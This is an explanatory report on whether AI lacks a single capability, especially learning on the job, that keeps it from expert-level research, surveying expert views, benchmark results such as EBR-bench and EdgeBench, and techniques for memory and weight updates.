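# Is one missing capability keeping AI from expert-level research?

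## What the two claims say and how they could be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a good part of the daily work of research. They search the literature, write and debug code, run computer experiments, analyse the results and, in mathematics, write proofs. People in the field disagree about what still separates these systems from human experts. Some hold that AI lacks one capability, most often the ability to learn on the job, and that it will not match experts until somebody works out how to build it in. Others hold that existing systems are already close, and that continuing the progress of the last few years will close the gap. Forecasts depend on which side is right, because forecasters can get a rough date by extending a steady trend, but not if progress is waiting on an invention.

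### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its developers train it on examples rather than writing its knowledge in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that they build a network of connected nodes, feed it an immense number of examples, and let an algorithm adjust the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. Pre-training, the first stage, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and gives the model broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

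A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world" (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). Anything a model learns about a particular job therefore has to fit in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The model loses that text when the session ends, unless something saves it elsewhere.

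An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal and code. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, keeps notes and manages memory (Bengio and colleagues call it scaffolding). Engineers can sometimes use a better harness to make up for a capability the model itself lacks. For instance, a file of notes that the agent rereads at the start of each session is a crude substitute for memory.

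A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a human baseline is the score people reach on the same tasks. Benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap" and attribute it partly to test questions appearing in the models' training data and partly to test conditions that are tidier than real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks far exceed what AI achieves on research work inside OpenAI and Google, and that the difference is growing. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that equals people across nearly all cognitive work.

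### The claims at full strength

In the strongest version of the claim that AI lacks one capability, models already exceed most people at many tasks and will keep improving at them, but research also requires a capability that these improvements don't affect. If this is true, research projects will keep failing at the same point however much the other capabilities improve, and AI will advance sharply once somebody supplies the missing one.

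In a widely read version of this view, *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Patel (2025) called continual learning a huge bottleneck. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience during use, without loss of earlier skills. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) quotes Hassabis as leaning towards the view that "one or two more big breakthroughs" are needed, such as continual learning, better memory and better long-term planning. In February Hassabis expected AGI in five to eight years, but by October he expected it within two or three, according to 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. He may still think the breakthroughs are needed but expect them sooner.

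Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several others who share the view, though it notes there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wants systems with a "world model", an internal picture of how one action leads to another. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is building agents that keep learning from their own experience, and puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. These men agree that something is missing, but they do not all name the same thing. If each is right, AI has several gaps, and the claim that it has only one is false.

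Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* contains one of the better statements of the opposing claim, though he goes on to argue against it. As he describes it, the large AI companies train models on millions of tasks whose results a program can check, across thousands of practice environments. They are betting that this will teach the models a general ability to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Models need vastly more examples than people do, but the company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. On this view, how well the model learns within a session matters more. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become net productive. If a context window could hold those six months, the model's weights would never have to change. The precedent is natural language processing, where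 more computing power solved problems that researchers had considered fundamental.

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Trenton Bricken, also at Anthropic, went further in an interview that Patel quotes, saying that even if AI progress stalled completely, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does. Its claim is about general intelligence "by reasonable standards", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and a system could meet those standards without being any good at running a research project.

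The two camps partly agree. Douglas accepts that continual learning needs solving, and Hassabis thinks large models will be a key component of AGI, whether or not they are the only one. They disagree about what will close the gap to expert-level research. More computing power, more data, more practice tasks, longer context windows and better harnesses all count as more of the same, while a model whose weights keep improving in use, without forgetting, would count as a leap. The boundary is unclear, because Hassabis includes innovation in what he means by scaling up, and Patel expects companies to release a broken early version of continual learning well before a complete one. If the capability arrives gradually, both camps will say they were right, so it is more useful to look at where AI fails and what makes the failures stop.

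### Three readings of "expert level"

In this report, "expert level" means performing as well as a typical qualified professional on the same task, with comparable time and resources. This is a lower bar than "expert" on the Google DeepMind scale that Todd describes in *Do we already have AGI?*. On that scale, an AI is "competent" when it beats the 50th percentile of skilled people and "expert" only at the 90th, so the typical professional corresponds to "competent". The definition includes time and resources because performance depends on them. A reader of Todd's essay objected that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and far more capable again with mathematical software, so "human level" means little until someone specifies the conditions.

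The kind of task matters even more. The easiest standard to meet is matching experts on exam questions, whose answers the examiner already knows. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 leading models scored over 90% on undergraduate-level exams in subjects from chemistry to law, and over 80% on graduate-level science questions. In July 2025, models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By this standard, AI had largely reached expert level before the current debate began.

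Equality on assigned tasks requires more. Someone else picks the question and decides what would count as done, and the AI does the work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's later *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more sober picture. It estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded without help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over, according to a caution from OpenAI reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló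 que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The 46% figure is also hard to interpret without a human baseline, because skilled people fail at assigned research tasks too.

An independent researcher also chooses the question, decides on the approach and judges whether the result is good. OpenAI treats building an automated AI researcher as a separate goal, with a target of March 2028, and says that for now people set the priorities and assess the results. Impressive output alone doesn't show that an AI can work independently. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) makes very large claims, including that AI helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but still says that humans set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

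A test can also set this bar too high. Hassabis has proposed giving an AI only the science known before 1901 and seeing whether it reaches the results in Einstein's 1905 papers, but a typical professional physicist of 1905 would have failed that test.

Some of the disagreement disappears once people specify what they mean by "expert-level research". Todd, for example, rates current AI as expert-level on coding tasks that take several hours and on questions with known answers, but below expert level on novel research. The claim that a capability is missing is most plausible if the term means working as an independent researcher.

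### One weak step or five mediocre ones

A bottleneck is a step or capability that limits the whole so strongly that improving anything else helps little. For example, suppose a project has five steps that must all succeed, and success at one does not affect the chances at the others. The chance of finishing the project is then the product of the chances for the five steps.

In an uneven project, AI succeeds at four steps 90% of the time and at the fifth 20% of the time, so it succeeds at all five about 13% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2). In an even project, AI succeeds at each step 67% of the time, which also gives an overall success rate of about 13% (0.67⁵). The overall rate is not enough to tell the two projects apart, even though improvements in AI would affect them very differently.

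| Change | Uneven project (four steps at 90%, one at 20%) | Even project (five steps at 67%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% |
| Raise one weak step to 90% | 59% | 18% |
| Make one weak step perfect | 66% | 20% |
| Make the other four steps perfect | 20% | 67% |

Raising one step's success rate multiplies the whole project's success rate by the same factor. Going from 20% to 90% multiplies it by 4.5, while going from 67% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.34. The last row shows the bottleneck most clearly, because the uneven project succeeds no more than 20% of the time even when every other step is perfect. The even project has no single bottleneck, so it needs work on all five steps, and broad progress is a good way to get it.

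Economists use "bottleneck" in a related but different sense. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) repeats a definition by the economist Restrepo, on which a task is a bottleneck if, for output to grow without limit, either the work put into that task or the value of a little more of that work must also grow without limit. Many tasks can meet this condition at once, whereas the dispute about AI is over whether one thing is holding research back now. If so, fixing it should lead to sudden progress. Ethan Mollick describes a precedent in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, where he uses the term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. He cites Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro as a case where progress came suddenly once a capable language model could direct the image model.

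This calculation can't settle anything about real research, for two reasons. First, one capability can affect several steps. Poor memory could be why all five steps of the even project have a 67% chance of success, and fixing it might raise them all to 90% and the project to 59%. So a single missing capability can hold a project back even when every step is equally likely to succeed. Second, a weak step can be retried. If a reliable check shows when it has failed, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts raise a 20% chance of success to 89%. Retrying can therefore remove a bottleneck without any new capability when results are easy to check, but otherwise somebody first has to recognise the failure.

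### Three tests for a single bottleneck

**Shared cause.** If one capability is missing, people who trace failed projects back to their origin should keep finding the same cause, whatever the field and whichever step went wrong. But a broad enough label can fit any failure. "Poor judgement" can cover a badly chosen question, an overlooked bug and a premature claim of success, which may have unrelated causes. Anyone who proposes a common cause should be able to say which failures it would not explain.

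One test is to supply the suspected missing capability from outside, for example by having a person choose the agent's question or a harness keep its notes. If most of the failures then disappear, that capability was the bottleneck. In the table, a perfect substitute at one weak step raises the uneven project to 66% but the even one only to 20%. This test comes nearest to an experiment, but helpers tend to supply more than the one capability being tested. An expert who corrects an agent contributes memory, knowledge and judgement together, so a jump in success doesn't show which was missing. Narrower help is more informative, such as keeping notes without giving advice, or choosing among the agent's own ideas without adding new ones.

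**Persistence.** If a capability is missing, a particular kind of failure should stay about as common while models improve at everything else. Testing this requires separate success rates for each kind of work, tracked over several generations of models, because an average can hide large differences. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. But low rates at one date do not show a bottleneck. If the weak step of the uneven project rose from 20% to 40%, the success rate for the whole project would rise from 13% to 26%, and it would be hard to argue that ordinary progress cannot improve that step.

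The results might not favour either claim. Failures could share a cause and disappear with outside help, but also become rarer with each new model. The gap would then be real, and ordinary progress would be closing it. Failures could also persist for several unrelated reasons. AI would then need more than one breakthrough, and both claims would be wrong.

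## Learning on the job as the missing capability

People most often name continual learning as the missing capability. Someone who does a job for six months gets better at it, while a language model starts every session with the abilities it had on the first day. How much this explains the gap between AI and expert researchers depends on how much of their skill researchers learn on the job, and on whether notes and long context windows can substitute for memory.

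### Why a deployed model does not learn

A released model's weights don't change when a user praises or corrects an answer, because developers adjust them in large batches before release, as Transformer explains. Developers have reasons not to let every conversation change the model. Malicious users could teach it to be racist, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that the results of earlier safety tests may not apply to a model that keeps learning.

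A model can still learn within a session. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes co-writing an essay with one. Its first suggestions were bad, so he rewrote a paragraph himself. After he showed it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

The obvious remedy is to train the model further on what happened in the session, but this can damage what it already knew. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2026) describes this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, as new learning that degrades performance on older tasks. It happens because a training algorithm measures the model's error on the training examples and adjusts each weight to reduce it. If all the examples come from the new task, the calculation doesn't include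 error on the old one, as *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at zero. The first task requires *a* + *b* = 2, and training moves both weights equally, to 1 and 1. The second task requires *a* = 3, so training raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1. The model now gives 4 on the first task instead of 2, because it learned the tasks one after the other. Training on both together would have found *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, which satisfies both.

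Developers can avoid much of the damage by mixing old examples in with the new ones. This is practical for occasional updates to one model, but much harder if the model has to change every day or differently for each user.

Researchers disagree about how badly large models forget. Transformer mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more, but Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, argues that size and pre-training both reduce forgetting. His best evidence is that companies already train models in successive stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Sutton goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital.

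Solving that problem might not be enough, because Lampinen thinks the larger remaining gap is in cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next easier to learn. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up a new one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any mathematician, but they don't reliably learn a new field that efficiently.

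### Patel's argument

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks and complained mainly that they stayed at 5. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked. He compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions, a method that wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the instructions became.

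He concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, even if companies collected more training data. He estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) discussed the practice environments that AI companies were buying to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He described a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its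 slides differently, and a separate training pipeline for every such task would cost more than it saved.

**Does useful work depend on knowledge gained on the job?** Amodei partly answered this in a February 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rarely complain that it hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel objected that programmers have an unusual advantage because the codebase acts as a memory outside the model. Amodei replied that by reading the code, the model learns what a new employee might take six months to learn.

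Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the deciding factor is how much of a job's knowledge people have written down. Much of a computational research project is in code, logs and papers. But a group may not have recorded why it abandoned an approach two years ago, and the biologist's skill at reading her own slides isn't written down either. Patel had a small version of this problem with Claude Code, which would undo an optimisation because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it.

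Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a comment on the June essay. He thought AI couldn't do most useful tasks for reasons other than its inability to learn on the job. At the time, agents could not match a person given three hours on a software task, and a person has little time to learn on the job in three hours. Models have improved a great deal since, but the reasoning still applies to short tasks. OpenAI estimates that its agents fail at more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours. A lack of continual learning is unlikely to be the main cause, unless the people the agents were compared with already knew the codebase well.

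**Can companies train the skills beforehand?** Companies are betting that enough varied practice produces a general ability, a possibility Patel's dilemma leaves out. Amodei defended that bet by comparing it with pre-training, which was never meant to cover every sentence either. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, learned from a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the web and could continue patterns it had never seen, such as a list of house sizes and prices. If practice environments work the same way, a company would produce a model that learns new tasks quickly by buying more of them. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train models to use common tools once for everybody. Experiments can test how well models do in environments unlike any they trained on.

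**Does slow adoption show that a capability is missing?** Patel calls the usual explanation for slow adoption, that firms take time to absorb technology, "cope". He argues that firms hire people all the time, and an AI should be easier to hire because it can read all of a company's messages in minutes and the company can copy one that does good work. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower.

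Amodei's best counterexample is again Claude Code. Individual developers and start-ups adopt it months before large enterprises do, because the enterprises have to get it through legal, security and budget reviews. Both groups get the same product, so at least that part of the delay comes from the firms. He doesn't claim this explains everything, and he told Patel he doesn't believe AI is basically at AGI. He also gave Anthropic's revenue as about $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would close a gap of four orders of magnitude in four years, though Amodei expects growth to slow. Low revenue in 2025 is decent evidence that models lacked something employers wanted, but it can't show that the missing thing was continual learning.

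Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI rejects the premise that machines have to learn as people do. Transformer quotes him as saying that developers need only "keep scaling systems and we'll get something indistinguishable from how humans do it". According to the blog post *do we need models to be continuous learners?*, he draws a comparison with a Boeing 747, which flies well without working like a bird. Greenblatt thinks people learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. AI is worse at judging its own results and needs more examples to learn from them, but he regards these as differences of degree, and both are shrinking.

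AI may speed up AI research before it can learn on the job as people do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to Patel that he put even odds on human-like continual learning by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up the research needed to invent it. Greenblatt also expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners. In December Patel called this implausible, since the automated researcher would have to solve a problem that has defeated people for decades while lacking a learning ability that children have. But Lampinen points out that a language model can still find something new in a field of mathematics even if a mathematician would learn that field more efficiently, and he notes that models have recently appeared to do so.

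Patel's December essay also weakens the case for a single missing capability. He expects companies to make significant progress on continual learning by 2030 and then find that AI still needs "X, Y, and Z". He had already seen this happen with general understanding and reasoning, which people once thought would be enough for AGI.

### Substitutes for memory and ways to change the weights

Most current work treats continual learning as managing context, according to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026). Engineers leave the model unchanged and choose which text to give it. A smaller group of researchers is trying to change the model's weights.

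| Method | What it stores | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context window | The full text of the work so far | Memory, which grows with every word | Models can lose track before the window is full |
| Saved notes and summaries | Whatever the model chose to write down | Small | Reasons and unwritten know-how drop out, and old notes can mislead |
| Retrieval | Documents in an outside database | Building and searching the database | It cannot supply a skill that nobody wrote down |
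| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | A small set of extra weights | A short training run | It is too small for large changes in skill |
| Retraining on generated examples | New facts, in the weights | A second model to write the examples, plus training | Exact numbers |
| Titans and Nested Learning | Weights that update during use | A new model design | Nobody has shown that they work in the largest models |

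Amodei has the most confidence in long context. He describes learning within a context window as like human learning on the job, but weaker and shorter-lived, and says a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) can amount to days of human learning. By a rough calculation, that is far short of Patel's six months. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read 15 million words, or about 20 million tokens, in six months of 125 working days. Transformer puts the longest windows at one to two million tokens, which is 5–10% of that total. Nobody reads all day, so the total is too high for reading alone, but people also learn from much that isn't text.

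A longer window also costs more to run. To avoid reprocessing all the earlier text for each new word, the system stores intermediate results in a KV cache. O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, point out that this cache grows in proportion to the context and soon takes up more memory than the model's weights. They work for Baseten, an AI infrastructure company, and want to move information from context into weights. Amodei calls longer context an engineering problem rather than a research one. However, Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* describes models that went off course while running a simulated vending-machine business and lost large sums well before their windows were full. Amodei suggests that models may deteriorate when developers train them on shorter contexts than they later have to handle.

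Notes require fewer resources and remain available after a session ends. *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats them as equivalent to compaction, in which a model nearing the end of its context window writes a summary and continues from that. It reports that Kimi K2.5 would bring up an old note whether or not it was relevant, while Claude ignored it. It predicts that the method will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 because newer models use notes better. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, one side argues that a note about where to look for a certain kind of bug is already a form of learning, and the other denies that such notes are adequate for real continual learning. For research, whether notes help an agent find the next bug faster probably matters more than whether they count as learning.

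Products that manage memory for an agent have so far done no better than keeping the earlier text. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on sequences of tasks in six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. The tasks in each sequence share something a system can learn, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy. The benchmark scores the gain from experience separately, so a model gets no credit for learning just because it starts out strong. The top system on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark is Claude Sonnet 4.6 working from its context alone, with a gain of 0.241 at an average cost of about $30. The same model inside Claude Code had the same gain and cost about $39. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* summarises the result as plain in-context learning beating dedicated memory products. The models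 at the top of the leaderboard are from before autumn 2026.

In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram argues for changing a model's weights. She says the bottleneck is now understanding new contexts rather than raw intelligence, and she wants to build these contexts into the weights as deeply as pre-training does. LoRA is the standard way to update a model with little compute. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, which take up about as much memory as a short phone video. Sparse memory finetuning, a 2025 method, gives a model a large bank of memory slots and updates only the few that matter most for the new material, so that most old knowledge stays untouched. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues from recent work on updating weights that continual learning may be closer than people assume, if the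 techniques scale.

Two designs from Google go further. Titans adds a small memory module whose weights change whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, divides the network into fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that stay stable. HOPE, a model built on that design, beat standard models on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, while the largest models may have a trillion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the design probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". Google's tests also didn't measure whether the model could learn a new skill in a real setting, which is what Patel cares about. The lead author, Ali Behrouz, said he doubted that his method would be enough.

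Retraining can already add facts to a model. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, so that no model could have seen the answers. In their method, Synapse, a second model writes news articles, questions and examples of right and wrong answers about the invented events, and the first model trains on them. Google's open model Gemma 3 then answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% with a competing method. The retrained models sometimes did worse than ordinary database search on exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane. Learning what happened in an invented election is also very different from learning to run a particular laboratory's experiments.

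### Measuring whether models improve with practice

The research organisation Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test learning from experience directly, and described it in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). An agent repeatedly plays Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose the game because it is complex, and obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play through the part Epoch uses. When the benchmark launched in July 2026, agents received the rules, a card database and a map. They played 10 or 30 times and were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs counted. They could carry lessons forward only in their notes and in the summaries that replaced old text.

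Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs, and all scored far below an expert human, who completed 20 of 21 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones, but only because they started with higher scores.

The agents' mistakes were basic. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a player making random moves loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds a day. They also tried few kinds of deck, even though they could use four-fifths of their playthroughs to experiment.

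Epoch then gave the agents an experienced player's strategy guide, but they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives. If their only problem had been failing to work out and record the right lessons, the guide should have closed most of the gap. The models seem to have been bad at applying lessons as well as discovering them, although Patel could reply that reading a guide is no substitute for practice. Epoch later wrote a more specific step-by-step guide, which helped more.

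The results changed within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, frontier models have on average scored above the median human and have occasionally matched the best. The human players were the 13 people who completed the study, each paid for up to 60 hours. According to *Benjamin Ou*, an Epoch AI staff page that summarises the October update, Astra did even better at first, getting a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch banned the card, which the best human player had also used, because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of one trick.

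A high score doesn't prove learning, since a strong model may play well from the start. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. To test for learning, Epoch compares a model's best score at the end of ten playthroughs with its best score when it gets only two. In late July, the difference was zero or negative for every model tested. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained two to three.

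This counts against the view that ordinary progress does not improve continual learning. The new models learned through notes and summaries, and Epoch observed that more capable models took better notes. By October, the new models had partly overcome a failure that looked complete in July, without updating their weights during use.

Epoch stopped running 18-playthrough tests because the extra practice had little effect on the models, whereas people can keep improving at this game over dozens of playthroughs. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch in July, found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes. It also thought the set-up held the models back, so the true gains could be larger. Epoch calculates learning differently for people, so it is hard to compare the models' gain of five objectives with human improvement.

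ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) points the other way from Epoch's launch result, with some of the same models. It gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields, which take human experts an average of 57 hours. The agents can run their own tests and submit work to a hidden judge for feedback. Averaged over all the tasks, the scores of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, rose along a smooth curve:

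S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S_max is the model's ceiling, the score it approaches over time, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β sets how sharply the score rises. With β = 1 and a t_mid of four hours, for example, a model reaches 20% of its ceiling after one hour, 50% after four and 75% after twelve. *EdgeBench* also reports that learning speed has roughly doubled every three months in frontier models released since September 2025. If a doubling halves t_mid, the same model would reach 86% of its ceiling in twelve hours instead of 75%. Each further doubling would add less to the twelve-hour score unless the ceiling also rose.

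The curve records the best score so far, so it would rise even if an agent learned nothing and kept guessing. Stronger evidence of learning is that agents did better in one continuous run than in several independent restarts, which means the earlier work was helping.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved on *EdgeBench* but not at Earthborne Rangers, probably because an *EdgeBench* agent keeps its half-finished program or proof and can build on it, while the board game restarts each time and leaves the agent with only its notes. A single computational research project looks more like *EdgeBench*, since the code and results accumulate, but a researcher's improvement from one project to the next looks more like the board game. The evidence that AI can learn in that second way is only a few months old.

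### Douglas's prediction at the end of 2026

Douglas predicted on the No Priors podcast that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). As of December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have claimed one. How badly the prediction has failed depends on what would count as satisfying. Unlike in July, models now get some benefit from practice through their notes, but no model in general use keeps what it learns in its weights and builds on it.

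Recent work shows that models are still far from learning on the job by changing their own weights. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes a November 2026 preprint in which researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and elsewhere let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them directly. The model could use graded practice problems in mathematics and test each edit before submitting it. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but the model withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions under that procedure. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Nobody appears to have replicated the result independently.

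Businesses can already buy a limited form of on-the-job learning. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, sells a service that collects feedback from a company's daily work and automatically uses it to retrain an open model, according to Inc. Russia. Its customers include Harvey, which uses the service to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. This resembles the incomplete early version that Patel, in December 2025, thought AI companies would probably release within a year. He thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years. Amodei was more optimistic in February 2026, when he saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two.

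## Other candidates, and whether they are one gap or several

Besides continual learning, researchers have proposed at least four candidates for the missing capability: learning from few examples, understanding the physical world, reliability, and adapting to unfamiliar problems. One invention might fix them all if they are symptoms of the same weakness. If they are separate problems, ordinary progress may already be solving some of them while others remain.

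### Learning from few examples

In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever describes asking a model to fix a bug. The model agrees the bug is there but introduces a second one while fixing it. When he points out the second bug, the model agrees again and brings back the first. He finds it hard to reconcile this with the high scores the same models get on difficult tests.

Sutskever's explanation is that models generalise badly, meaning they do much worse on problems unlike those they trained on, and that the way companies train them hides this. Companies have to choose which practice environments to build, and he suspects they take inspiration from benchmarks because they want good scores at release. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for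 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career, because of a general ability that didn't come from practice.

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay by a sceptic of near-term AGI, gives AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, as an example of poor sample efficiency. AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 games between people, about 18.5 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. It then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the level of the best human players.

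Sutskever thinks evolution only partly explains why people learn quickly. He accepts that it prepared them for vision and movement. He credits LeCun with the observation that people learn to drive in about ten hours, but notes that he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. Our ancestors did not do algebra or write software, however, and people still learn these from far less material than models need. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning.

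Sutskever only partly explains what that is. People have what reinforcement learning researchers call a value function, an estimate of how well a task is going before it is finished. A teenager learning to drive, for example, can tell that she is driving badly without waiting for an examiner. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it gets a grade, which may take thousands of steps. With a value function, a model that abandons an approach after a thousand steps can immediately learn to avoid it. But Sutskever says that a value function only speeds up learning, and that a model could do the same things without one. He believes there is a deeper principle but declined to describe it, because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely. Outsiders can therefore check only his diagnosis of the problem. He later clarified that scaling will keep improving models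 but "something important" will still be missing, according to The Decoder (2025).

The best reply is that sample efficiency has two meanings. Training a model takes an enormous amount of data, but the finished model may need little experience to learn a new task, which is what matters to a scientist using it. GPT-6 Astra now learns some unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people do. Inefficient training still matters where examples are scarce. Companies can generate millions of programming exercises, but nobody has millions of completed research projects with reliable grades.

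### Models of the physical world

LeCun's candidate is the world model. It is hard to learn one from text, which describes the world only indirectly, and also hard to learn one from video. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* explains that text comes in words that carry meaning, so a model can list the most likely next words and give each a probability. In video, a single pixel means almost nothing, and there are too many possible next frames to list. To predict what a car will do at a red light, a model needs concepts such as roads and stopping. V-JEPA 2, a Meta model based on LeCun's ideas, is an attempt to learn from video without predicting every pixel.

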